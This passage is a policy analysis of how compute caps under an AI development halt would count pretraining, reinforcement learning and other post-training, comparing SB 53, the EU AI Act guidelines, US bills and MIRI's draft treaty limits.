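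The gap under a halt would also be much longer. OpenAI went 14 months between the releases of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, or 23 months if GPT-4.5 doesn't count. Proposals for a halt usually call for years, and some for decades. People would retire or change fields, and the software would fall out of date unless somebody maintained it for other work. Moving to one new generation of chips took up most of Brockman's attention for 18 months, even though OpenAI's engineers were in constant practice. Restarting after several generations would be harder, unless the halt also froze chip production and the engineers came back to machines they knew.

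Training newcomers could make up some of the lost time. Chen said that replicating published work is the best way to develop research judgement, and recalled learning a great deal in 2018 by trying to match the training curves in papers exactly. Anyone could do this under a cap, using modest-sized runs. It would preserve basic skills for less money than maintaining a frontier team, but it wouldn't teach anyone what goes wrong on 100,000 chips.

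#### AI agents and engineers' practice

AI agents would move the result in the opposite direction, perhaps by a lot. Brockman said that in December 2025 OpenAI's models went from doing about 20 percent of a person's tasks to about 80 percent. An engineer who works closely with him writes low-level systems code, which large training runs depend on. Earlier models were no use for this work, but by the spring of 2026 the engineer could give an agent a design document, and the agent would write the code, add measurements to it, and use a profiler (a program that finds slow code) to speed it up until it was as fast as the engineer wanted.

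Agents can also help diagnose faults. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* cites early testers who found the model better at understanding why a system was failing and where the fix belonged. OpenAI chose which testers to cite, but Josh McGrath also relies on Codex in this way, to make sense of other people's code in the middle of the night. This is close to the sixth skill on the pretraining checklist, tracing a fault to its cause.

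A retained model would lose none of this during a halt. Its owner could keep the code, logs and incident reports from old runs, and an agent could read them all in an afternoon. People who had never pretrained a large model could then do much of the work that once took an experienced team, as long as they could judge the results. If agents can do most of the engineering, the loss of human practice would lengthen breakout time much less than it would have in 2024.

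The counting rule would also affect how good the agents became. Under a pretraining-only rule, the owner of a retained model could use unlimited reinforcement learning to make it better at machine learning engineering. Developers already buy tasks for this purpose. Kourabi and Patel report that researchers at Google DeepMind have been especially interested in coding and computer tasks related to machine learning, and that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. A total-compute rule or a tight separate cap on post-training would slow that progress. A pretraining-only rule might therefore preserve the ability to restart pretraining even if engineers learned nothing about it from reinforcement learning, because the agents doing the engineering for them would improve.

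Using agents can weaken human skills, though, with or without a cap. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said that software engineers were all becoming managers and directors who supply vision, judgement and feedback, and no longer need to know the exact library or syntax. In the spring, Kantrowitz had asked him about a remark that running a fleet of agents can make people feel they are losing touch with a problem. Brockman agreed that this was a danger and said that people should hand over low-level work only once they have come to trust the system doing it.

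That trust would be hard to build during a halt. Brockman said that OpenAI's planned AI researcher would still need managing, much as a junior researcher tends to go down a useless path if left alone for too long. The manager would not need the mechanical skills but would have to be able to review the output and give direction. In a pretraining run, that means deciding whether a strange loss curve is harmless or a reason to roll back, which GPT-4.5's builders found difficult even with years of recent experience. Developers could rehearse with agents by injecting faults into smaller runs, but they could not test the agents or their supervisors at full size until the first frontier run after the halt.

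## Grok 4 under a cap that counts only pretraining

OpenAI made large gains by further training an old base model, but it has not published how much compute that took. Elon Musk's company xAI has said that reinforcement learning on Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, used about as much compute as pretraining. A cap that counts only pretraining would not cover that reinforcement learning.

### What xAI disclosed

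According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 chips. New software and algorithms made the training six times as compute-efficient. xAI also collected automatically gradable tasks in many subjects beyond mathematics and programming.

The claim of equal compute comes from a chart in the launch video. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), takes the chart to suggest that reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining. xAI also claimed a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but accounts differ on what it was compared with. R&D World reports that co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times as much as any rival model, while Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports ten times as much as Grok 3.

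The chart probably compares chip time, and chips perform fewer FLOP per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. *Thomson* (2026) estimates that, in the further training of an existing model, chips ran at 85 percent utilisation in continued pretraining and at 35 and 56 percent in two stages of reinforcement learning. At those rates, reinforcement learning performs roughly 40 to 65 percent as many FLOP as pretraining in the same chip time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 4.6×10^26 FLOP. If Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining, its reinforcement learning used about 2×10^26 to 3×10^26 FLOP.

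Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If each H100 ran at 10^15 FLOP a second, Grok 3's pretraining would have taken about 128 million H100-hours, roughly half of Grok 4's total, which fits the chart. But at the slower speeds that Epoch AI assumes for other models, Grok 3's pretraining alone would have taken more than 246 million. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 figures are based on vague public statements, so they can't confirm the split between pretraining and post-training.

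The extra training clearly improved the model. During reinforcement learning, its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many subjects, rose from single digits to about 25 percent without tools, according to a transcript of the launch in *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025). But Transformer reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One explanation is that xAI used more compute where other developers had better algorithms.

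### The split in later models

Reinforcement learning had only recently reached this scale. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 100,000 chip-hours of it for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. That was 3.75 percent of the pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). In the following year, several developers used more compute for post-training than had been used for pretraining. Digital Applied reports that Cursor did so with Composer 1.5, which it built on another developer's base model.

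| Model | Further training ÷ pretraining | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.04 | Reinforcement learning |
| Grok 4 | About 1 | Reinforcement learning, probably in chip time |
| Composer 1.5 | More than 1 | All post-training |
| Beam | About 1 to 3 | Reinforcement learning, estimated from the number of chips |
| Composer 2 | About 3 | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning |
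| Composer 2.5 | About 5.7 | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning |

The highest ratios of post-training to pretraining compute come from companies that use relatively small base models or build on someone else's. The largest developers rarely publish the split, but Ord guessed in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still using slightly less compute for post-training than for pretraining. Their ratios may not have risen since, because pretraining has grown too. OpenAI built GPT-5.5 on a new base model, and Grok 4.7 has a larger base model than its predecessors.

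### Applying the rule

If a rule capping only pretraining had taken effect just after xAI finished pretraining Grok 4, the reinforcement learning would have been legal, and xAI could have repeated it as often as it liked. If the rule had taken effect earlier, with a cap of 10^26 FLOP, pretraining on the scale of Grok 3 would have used almost five times the allowed compute. But xAI could still have pretrained a smaller model up to the cap and used the rest of its chip time for reinforcement learning, so the rule would not have left any chips idle.

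The owner of the hypothetical Model M, pretrained with 5×10^25 FLOP, could do the same. If it used 200,000 H100s for reinforcement learning for a year, at 5 to 20 percent of their 16-bit peak, they would perform about 3×10^26 to 1.3×10^27 FLOP, or 6 to 25 times M's pretraining compute. Newer sites would allow much more. SemiAnalysis describes the original Colossus, at about 300 megawatts, as modest next to the gigawatt clusters that followed.

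Work on this scale would keep more pretraining skills in use than the smaller runs described earlier. xAI has not published how it divided Colossus between the trainer and the rollouts. If it used the same division as Reflection did for Beam, the trainer had 32,000 to 40,000 chips, at least twice as many as Llama 3's pretraining run. Keeping a synchronous job of that size running would give engineers full practice in recovering from hardware failures and in splitting a model across thousands of chips.

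The rule also doesn't cap continued pretraining of retained models. A company that alternated continued pretraining with reinforcement learning would also give its engineers practice in data work and in diagnosing numerical faults, as Composer 2 illustrated. They could then keep four of the six skills on the checklist at least partly in use.

Developers would practice the other two skills, choosing an architecture and predicting the results of a large run from small ones, only on new models below the cap. Reinforcement learning also has forecasting methods that use similar experiments, but they usually predict how one existing model will improve with more training, while a new pretraining run requires a forecast for a model that does not exist yet.

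### The incentive to move compute

Without a cap, a developer with spare chips compares the gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running the finished model). A cap that counts only pretraining rules out pretraining above the limit. Reinforcement learning then becomes attractive even if each FLOP yields much less than it would in pretraining, because the developer already owns the chips and the main alternative is serving more customers. The more capability the extra reinforcement learning adds, the more it undermines the cap's purpose.

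#### Ord's estimate

Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning is pessimistic. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show how the model's score on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose with more reinforcement learning and with longer thinking. A hundredfold increase in thinking raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The gain from reinforcement learning was about half as large, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

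OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this rate. The score rose from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold, or roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase. Ord also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which probably used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Ord compared reinforcement learning with pretraining using outside estimates that 100 times as much pretraining is worth about 1,000 times as much inference. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, matching one of these steps would take 1,000² = 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

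Early increases in reinforcement learning took little extra compute because it started so small. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9 percent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large, since (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. Ord therefore expected that, after GPT-5, developers could make at most one more tenfold increase without greatly raising total compute.

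If Model M had already had as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, the year on 200,000 chips would increase its total reinforcement learning by a factor of about 7 to 26. At Ord's rate, that would add 13 to 21 points in the middle of the scale on a test like AIME, or about a fifth of a GPT generation. A second year would roughly double the total and add only 4 or 5 more points. If M had started with only 1 percent as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, the first year would add about half a generation. Either way, most of the gain from compute would come early in a halt.

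#### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much these charts can show, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and Ord read the slopes from a small number of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget, and developers have since built better and more varied tasks.

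Cursor's results support Epoch AI's doubts. Composer 2.5 had about 1.9 times as much further training as Composer 2 on the same base model. At Ord's rate, that would add about 4 points, but scores rose by 6 to 11 points on the three tests Cursor reported for both models. This doesn't refute Ord's estimate, because scores on different tests rise at different rates with compute, and Cursor changed its methods as well as its compute. But a pretraining-only rule would not stop the owner of a retained model from changing its methods too.

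Ord's comparison also matters for inference, which the rule doesn't cap. Much of the benefit of the first reasoning models came from using much longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times as long in one of Ord's examples. The owner of a retained model would have to pay for this extra reasoning on every task, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

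#### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues ran experiments to measure the returns directly. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training. In each run they fitted the pass rate to an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the rate approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

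A hypothetical model starts at 20 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent, a C_mid of 5,000 chip-hours and B = 1. It would reach 40 percent after 5,000 chip-hours, 56 percent after 50,000 and just under 60 percent after 500,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points and the next adds about 3.

The team tested the method by fitting the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and using it to predict the rest. The model's performance at 100,000 chip-hours closely matched the forecast. The team's training recipe, ScaleRL, also reached a higher ceiling than several popular alternatives. In one comparison, computing the final layer in 32 bits rather than 16 raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Allowing longer answers and using larger batches also raised it, but both slowed early progress.

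Khatri and colleagues found an even higher ceiling when they applied the same recipe to the larger Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion weights for each token. It surpassed the 8-billion-weight model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This is the best evidence that a cap on pretraining would also limit later training, since a retained model cannot become a larger one. However, engineers could keep raising the ceiling with better recipes and tasks, and nobody has published a ceiling for a frontier-sized model trained on a wide mixture of work.

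#### How the base affects later training

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence on pretraining more closely in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, using chess as a small substitute for language that needs less compute. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion weights on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of the two stages, a lower pretraining loss strongly predicted a better score after reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more data also improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion weights, trained on mathematical text.

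Shen and colleagues used the chess results to calculate the best way to divide a fixed budget. Reinforcement learning's best share rose with the budget, from about 20 percent for a 50-million-weight model to 28 percent for one with 680 million weights. A cap that counts only pretraining could push a developer far above those shares, toward levels like Composer 2.5's 85 percent, and the developer would get less from each FLOP than if it could divide its compute freely. But the chess budgets were hundreds of thousands of times smaller than Model M's pretraining, and the best share may be quite different at frontier scale. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that the best share does not always rise with the budget and also depends on how reliable the training feedback is.

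Shen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made the models much more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt. For the larger models, it barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and extra pretraining often raised that chance more. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes found good moves that the model had almost never considered, but it also reinforced wrong ones. If frontier models behave the same way, the owner of a retained model would gain more in reliability than in the range of problems the model can solve. Reliability still matters a great deal for agents, which have to get many steps right in a row.

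Outside language models, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents from scratch to play two video games. Performance was predictable up to 100 times the compute of the small runs when they measured it with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points in one game and 241 in the other. It also made the best model size about 2.7 times larger, so a developer restricted to one size would fall further behind the best possible result as its budget grew. But one of the games showed irregularities at small scales, and Zheng and colleagues argue that an arbitrary environment need not follow a scaling law.

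Together, these studies suggest that a cap on pretraining would eventually limit reinforcement learning too, but only after large early gains. They give no reliable estimate of when a frontier model would reach that limit.

### Where pretraining ends

The rule needs a definition of pretraining that developers can't easily evade. If pretraining means training from random weights until the first save, a developer could train an enormous new model up to the cap, save it, and call the remaining 99 percent of the work continued pretraining. To prevent this, the law could exempt only models that existed before it took effect. But a company that expected the cap could prepare by briefly training and saving a much larger model than any it had finished.

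Counting all next-token training, including continued pretraining, would close both routes. It would also stop the owner of Model M from training it on new documents at any useful scale once its total reached the cap. The law would still need to define how much a model may change before it counts as new. Cursor added some randomly initialized layers to Composer 2. A developer could add far more and gradually enlarge the retained model.

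The loss function does not provide a clean boundary either. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show that pretraining, fine-tuning and some forms of reinforcement learning can all use the same next-token loss, with a different weighting for each token:

loss = −(sum over tokens of weighting × log probability) / (number of tokens)

Tokens of ordinary text get a weight of 1. In fine-tuning, answer tokens get 1 and question tokens get 0. In reinforcement learning, tokens in the model's failed attempts get 0, and those in successful attempts get 1 divided by the pass rate. If two of eight attempts succeed, the pass rate is 0.25, so tokens in both successful attempts get a weight of 4. The reinforcement learning step amounts to next-token training on the model's own correct answers. This doesn't cover every method. For example, the simple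 form of GRPO that gives failed attempts a negative advantage also makes those attempts less likely.

Song and colleagues tried this on a model of 124 million weights. They mixed worked reasoning puzzles into the last part of its pretraining, and later trained it simultaneously on puzzles, ordinary text and its own successful attempts. It did better on the puzzles than a model trained in separate stages with the same total compute. If the method works for large models, a developer could train a frontier model in one continuous run with no obvious end to pretraining. A regulator would have to count the whole run or stop counting at an arbitrary point.

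Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, creates a different gap. The owner of a retained model could improve it with unlimited reinforcement learning, have it write many high-quality solutions, and then pretrain a small new model on them, below the cap. Epoch AI describes the same technique, distillation, as one reason that small models match larger, older ones, though it notes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle. The new model would benefit from the compute used to improve its teacher and write the text, but that compute would not count toward the new model's pretraining total.

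### Arguments for and against the rule

The best argument for a pretraining-only rule is that a developer can calculate pretraining compute before training starts. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to predict, because it depends on how long the rollouts are, how many the system discards, and whether the grader is a large model. *Thomson*'s developers had to estimate chip utilisation for their large model from a smaller one, and the figures for reinforcement learning had margins of 17 and 19 percentage points. They also had to count 32 extra chips that ran the judges.

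Opponents can reply that defining pretraining brings back much of the complexity, and that the rule makes inspection harder. A site with 200,000 busy chips might be doing legal reinforcement learning, legal continued pretraining or an illegal new pretraining run. An inspector might recognise reinforcement learning from its many inference servers, but from outside, continued pretraining looks almost the same as a new pretraining run. The inspector would need to know which weights the run started from to tell them apart. A limit on all large training runs would make such a site suspicious whatever its operator was doing.

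A second argument for the rule is that it limits the kind of scaling researchers understand best. They have studied pretraining scaling laws since 2020, and drafters can predict roughly what a larger run would produce. The returns to reinforcement learning vary with the recipe and the tasks, so nobody knows where to cap it. But the rule would leave this less predictable kind of training uncapped, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI's progress on what was reportedly a single base model shows that the gains can be large, and a retained model trained for machine learning engineering could help its owner find better recipes.

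Supporters of the rule might accept those gains to get an agreement. Companies would find it easier to support a cap that lets them keep improving their products, and their engineers would stay ready for a restart. That makes sense if the main aim is to prevent much larger base models for a year or two, but less sense if the aim is to hold capability roughly where it is, because developers would still have the chips and a strong reason to use them on their existing models. A halt of that second kind would have to count post-training as well, or limit it separately.

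## California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act: counting later training

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already count post-training compute together with pretraining compute. Neither law caps training, but a developer that passes the compute threshold takes on extra duties, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. Someone drafting a total-compute rule could borrow the two laws' methods for counting post-training.

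### One running total in SB 53

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in 2025. It applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, this total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. Model M, with 5×10^25 FLOP of pretraining, is below the threshold, but it would become a frontier model if its owner used more than 5×10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations.

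SB 53 doesn't name continued pretraining, which presumably counts as another material modification, and its definitions don't explain how large a change has to be to count as material. It is also unclear whether a company must count pretraining that someone else did. The definition of a frontier model includes the original run, whoever did it, but a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. Cursor could argue that its total for Composer 2 excludes Moonshot's pretraining of Kimi K2.5. Under SB 53, that reading would at worst let a company escape some duties, but under a cap it would let companies restart the count by selling a model.

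Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI regulation elsewhere. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Laws most often define frontier models by compute, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes, so drafters of a cap would be using a familiar measure.

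### What the European Commission counts

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. If a general-purpose model's training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the law presumes it is among the most advanced and poses systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The provider may argue that the model isn't that capable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has enforced these duties with fines since August 2, 2026.

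The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to calculate the total. They aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a general rule, providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Use of compute | Counts toward the total? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other update to the weights | Yes |
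| Generating training data that stays private, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Earlier training of any weights that the developer starts from or merges into the model | Yes |
| Generating training data that is public | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching the staff something | No |
| Training a model whose outputs then teach this one (distillation) | No |
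| Training a separate model to grade answers | No |

The entry on private training data matters most for reinforcement learning. The Commission's list doesn't mention rollouts, but they fit the description because they are text that a model generates and then learns from. Most of the chips in Beam's run were generating rollouts. A rule that counted only the calculations that update the weights would miss most of that work. The Commission uses this narrower count for models without systemic risk.

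Counting the earlier training of any starting weights also closes a gap in the pretraining-only rule. A developer that briefly trains a huge model, saves it and resumes later has to add up the compute from both periods of training.

However, Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes the total as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment". Read literally, this leaves out any training after release, which would be a problem in a cap because most retained models would already be in use. The Commission does ask providers to monitor the total throughout a model's life, and a cap should state this requirement explicitly.

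### A company that modifies someone else's model

The European Commission treats a model's original developer differently from other companies. It considers a model to begin with the large pretraining run, and all later training by the same provider to be part of that model. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that this training never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

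Another company becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a change of this size to alter the model's capabilities or risks significantly. It chose a fraction instead of a fixed number because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. In 2025 it thought few modifications would reach a third. Composer 2's further training used about three times as much compute as its base model's pretraining, which would be about nine times the limit.

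### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, nearly copies California's definition. It uses the same threshold and adds the original run to later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other substantial modification". The bill defines that last category as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing the weights or adding a feature. This is an odd way to define a category of training compute, and it leaves unclear whether continued pretraining counts. The sponsors probably meant to include it, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes the total as the original run plus any later substantial modification.

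The bill would let the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. This makes sense for a law meant to spare small companies as training gets cheaper, but a cap intended to hold capability steady would need to fall over time.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger proposals have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three House members, would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, require companies to set and obey limits on the growth of capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the obvious input, so the SAFE AI Act could lead to a real cap that covers post-training. Neither this comparison nor *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer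 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026) defines training compute, so the counting method may still be undecided.

A new California bill would cap the share of compute that the five fastest-moving AI companies can use for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Further training of a retained model might count toward the cap, depending on what the owner trained it to do.

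### Model M under a total cap of 10^26

A law could turn California's definition into a cap by banning the training of any model beyond 10^26 FLOP. Model M would have 5×10^25 FLOP left, or about 580,000 H100-days. In a worked example, the European Commission assumes that an H100 runs at half its 16-bit peak. At that speed, using the remaining allowance would take about 1.2 million H100-days.

This allowance is enough for a large run. Pretraining could continue for 88 days on a cluster like Llama 3's, with 16,384 H100s at the speed Meta reached. At Llama 3's failure rate, it would be interrupted unexpectedly about 680 times. Reinforcement learning on 10,500 H100s, at the slower speeds Epoch AI assumes, could last between nine months and three years.

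How much practice the rule allows in the long term depends on whether the law counts the training of each copy separately or together. SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines both measure compute for each model. The owner could therefore return to M's saved weights every year and train a new copy with another 5×10^25 FLOP, without any one copy exceeding the cap. If the law instead added up the training of all the copies, one 88-day run on the Llama 3 cluster would use the whole allowance, which is about nine days a year over a ten-year halt.

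The owner could also pretrain new models from random weights, with up to twice the compute used for M's pretraining. This would exercise all six skills on the checklist. A total cap set this high would therefore preserve pretraining skills better than any amount of further training on M. But the engineers still couldn't learn what goes wrong above 10^26 FLOP.

### Models already over the cap

If the cap were 10^25, like the EU threshold, Model M would already have used five times the limit. The EU gave providers of models released before August 2, 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Extra time wouldn't help under a cap, because the owner can't undo the training.

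Under a strict total-compute rule, the owner could keep running M but could not train it any further. Even ordinary fine-tuning, which would barely change its total, would be illegal, including training M to refuse a newly discovered kind of dangerous request. The owner could still improve M's performance by rewriting its instructions, connecting it to better tools or letting it reason for longer, since none of these changes the weights.

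Engineers could still pretrain new models with up to 10^25 FLOP, about three times the pretraining compute of Beam. They would keep many of their pretraining skills but get no practice post-training a model of M's size.

The law could avoid a total ban by exempting compute used before it took effect. The owner of Model M could then use a full 10^25 FLOP, or 12 days on 10,000 H100s. This would favour companies that already have large models, because M's total could reach 6×10^25 FLOP while a new competitor would have to stop at 10^25. Companies would also have a reason to pretrain the largest model they could before the law took effect.

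A narrower exemption for safety training would reduce these problems, but it would be hard to enforce. Safety fine-tuning uses the same software and chips as any other fine-tuning, so an inspector would have to examine the training examples. A small fixed allowance for every model over the cap would be easier to check, though it would in effect be a separate cap on post-training.

### A third of the original compute as a cap

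The Commission uses its one-third threshold to decide who is responsible for a model. If the threshold were used as a cap, it would limit all further training, by anyone, to a third of the pretraining compute. Model M's owner could use about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, or 193,000 H100-days. That is enough for about 29 days of continued pretraining on the Llama 3 cluster, or between three months and a year of reinforcement learning on 10,500 H100s. The team would get practice with a large synchronous job, but the run would be short compared with a frontier pretraining run.

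The table shows that the one-third rule and a total cap favour different models. The largest model in the table has 4.6×10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3.

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Further training under a total cap of 10^26 | Further training under a one-third rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 9×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
| 5×10^25 (Model M) | 5×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 |
| 4.6×10^26 | None | 1.5×10^26 |

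The one-third rule allows the most further training for the largest models, which are probably the ones that supporters of a halt worry about most. The Commission uses a fraction because the same change takes more compute in a larger model. That is a fair reason for assigning duties this way, but a weak one for letting the owner of the most capable model use the most compute.

The drafter would also have to prevent developers from using the allowance repeatedly. If each round of training could add a third of the model's total compute so far, three rounds would multiply the total by (4/3)^3, or about 2.4. The law could instead compare the combined compute of all rounds with that of the original pretraining.

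### Problems with measurement

The first difficulty is that developers often don't publish how much compute an older or open model has already used. When a company can't find or estimate the figure, the Commission lets it substitute the legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, the company may then use 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold, before it becomes the provider. This is only a fifth of what Model M's owner could use with proper records, so a cap with the same fallback would reward good record-keeping. A cap on total compute has the opposite effect, because a lower figure for past training leaves more room for new training. The regulator could discourage owners from losing their records by assuming a high figure for any model without them.

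Honest estimates are also imprecise. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent, so a reported 5×10^25 FLOP for Model M could be anywhere from 3.5×10^25 to 6.5×10^25. Under a total cap of 10^26, the remaining allowance would cover the same range, a nearly twofold difference. A provider may calculate compute from the model's size and training text or from chip time. Calculations from chip time are especially uncertain for reinforcement learning because the chips' actual speed varies so much.

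#### Generated data

The Commission's rules on generated data could make a large difference to the total. Suppose Model M has 500 billion weights and uses all of them for each token, so writing a token takes about 10^12 FLOP. If M writes 10 trillion tokens and its owner trains it on the best trillion, the writing takes 10^25 FLOP and the training takes 3×10^24. Both count if the data is private, for a total of 1.3×10^25 FLOP, but only the training counts if the owner publishes the data first.

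The Commission excludes public data because a developer may not be able to tell which public text came from a model. Under a cap, though, an owner could avoid most of the count by publishing its data. A drafter could close this gap by counting any data the owner generated, even if it is public.

#### Experiments and distillation

The Commission also excludes experiments whose only benefit is what the staff learn from them. This could be a large exclusion, given Mark Chen's remark about how much of OpenAI's compute goes into exploratory research. Counting experiments toward a later model's total would be difficult, because one experiment may influence many models or none. But excluding them means a total-compute rule does little to slow progress in algorithms. Engineers also still get plenty of practice running clusters, since they learn as much from a run they discard as from one they keep.

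Distillation is a more direct way around a total cap. Model M's owner could train ten copies of M, each in a different subject with 5×10^25 FLOP, and then train a single new model on their outputs. Under the Commission's method, the copies' training would not count toward the new model. If the owner merged the copies' weights instead, all of their training would count. The two methods might produce similar models, but only merging would exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

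### Arguments for and against total counting

The best argument for counting all training is that the regulator wouldn't have to decide where pretraining ends. Continued pretraining, reinforcement learning and mixtures of the two would all go into one total. The rule would also cover post-training like Grok 4's, which a pretraining-only rule leaves out. Large developers already calculate this total for the EU, so a cap based on it would need less new paperwork than one based on a new measure.

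One objection is that two models with the same total training compute can be very different, depending on how their developers divided it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Applying the rule also requires a complete training history of each model, even after the weights have passed through several companies. If a model is openly available, the regulator might not know who trained it further, or how much.

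Errors also matter more under a cap than under the existing laws. An EU provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. A regulator could have similar discretion over a cap, but companies would then lobby for exceptions, and the limit would be less predictable.

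A total-compute rule works best when the cap is well above the compute already used to train the retained models. It then limits how far anyone can improve them, while engineers keep practising on large runs. If the cap is below that amount, the rule bans training them further. Exempting past compute would avoid the ban but give the owners of the largest models a lasting advantage. A drafter who wants a low cap and a modest amount of further training would do better to set that amount directly.

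## The MIRI draft agreement: a separate, lower cap on post-training

The draft agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025 would let people keep and run the models they already have, but would limit each post-training run to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for training a new model. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft as an example of a treaty that the United States and China could lead, and they describe its numbers as best guesses that need more study.

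The limits have not changed since then, and MIRI repeated all of them in its May 2026 summary. In July 2026, Scher and colleagues published a shorter version in conference proceedings that keeps the limits for new models but leaves the post-training limit to the full draft. MIRI has since published work on related questions, such as how longer reasoning affects compute thresholds, but no revised agreement.

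### Definitions and limits

The draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's weights by gradient-based or other learning methods, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the run that first optimises the weights on large datasets, before any adaptation to particular tasks, and post-training is any training run after that. The draft also treats all training of an AI created before the agreement took effect as post-training, which matters a great deal for retained models.

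Continued pretraining of Model M would therefore count as post-training, so there is no need to decide where pretraining ends for old models. This also prevents an owner from evading the pretraining cap by briefly training an enormous model and saving it just before the law takes effect, because the owner could then add only 10^23 FLOP.

| Name in the draft | FLOP | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Runs above it need a report and approval in advance |
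| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | No post-training run may exceed it |
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | No training run of any kind may exceed it |

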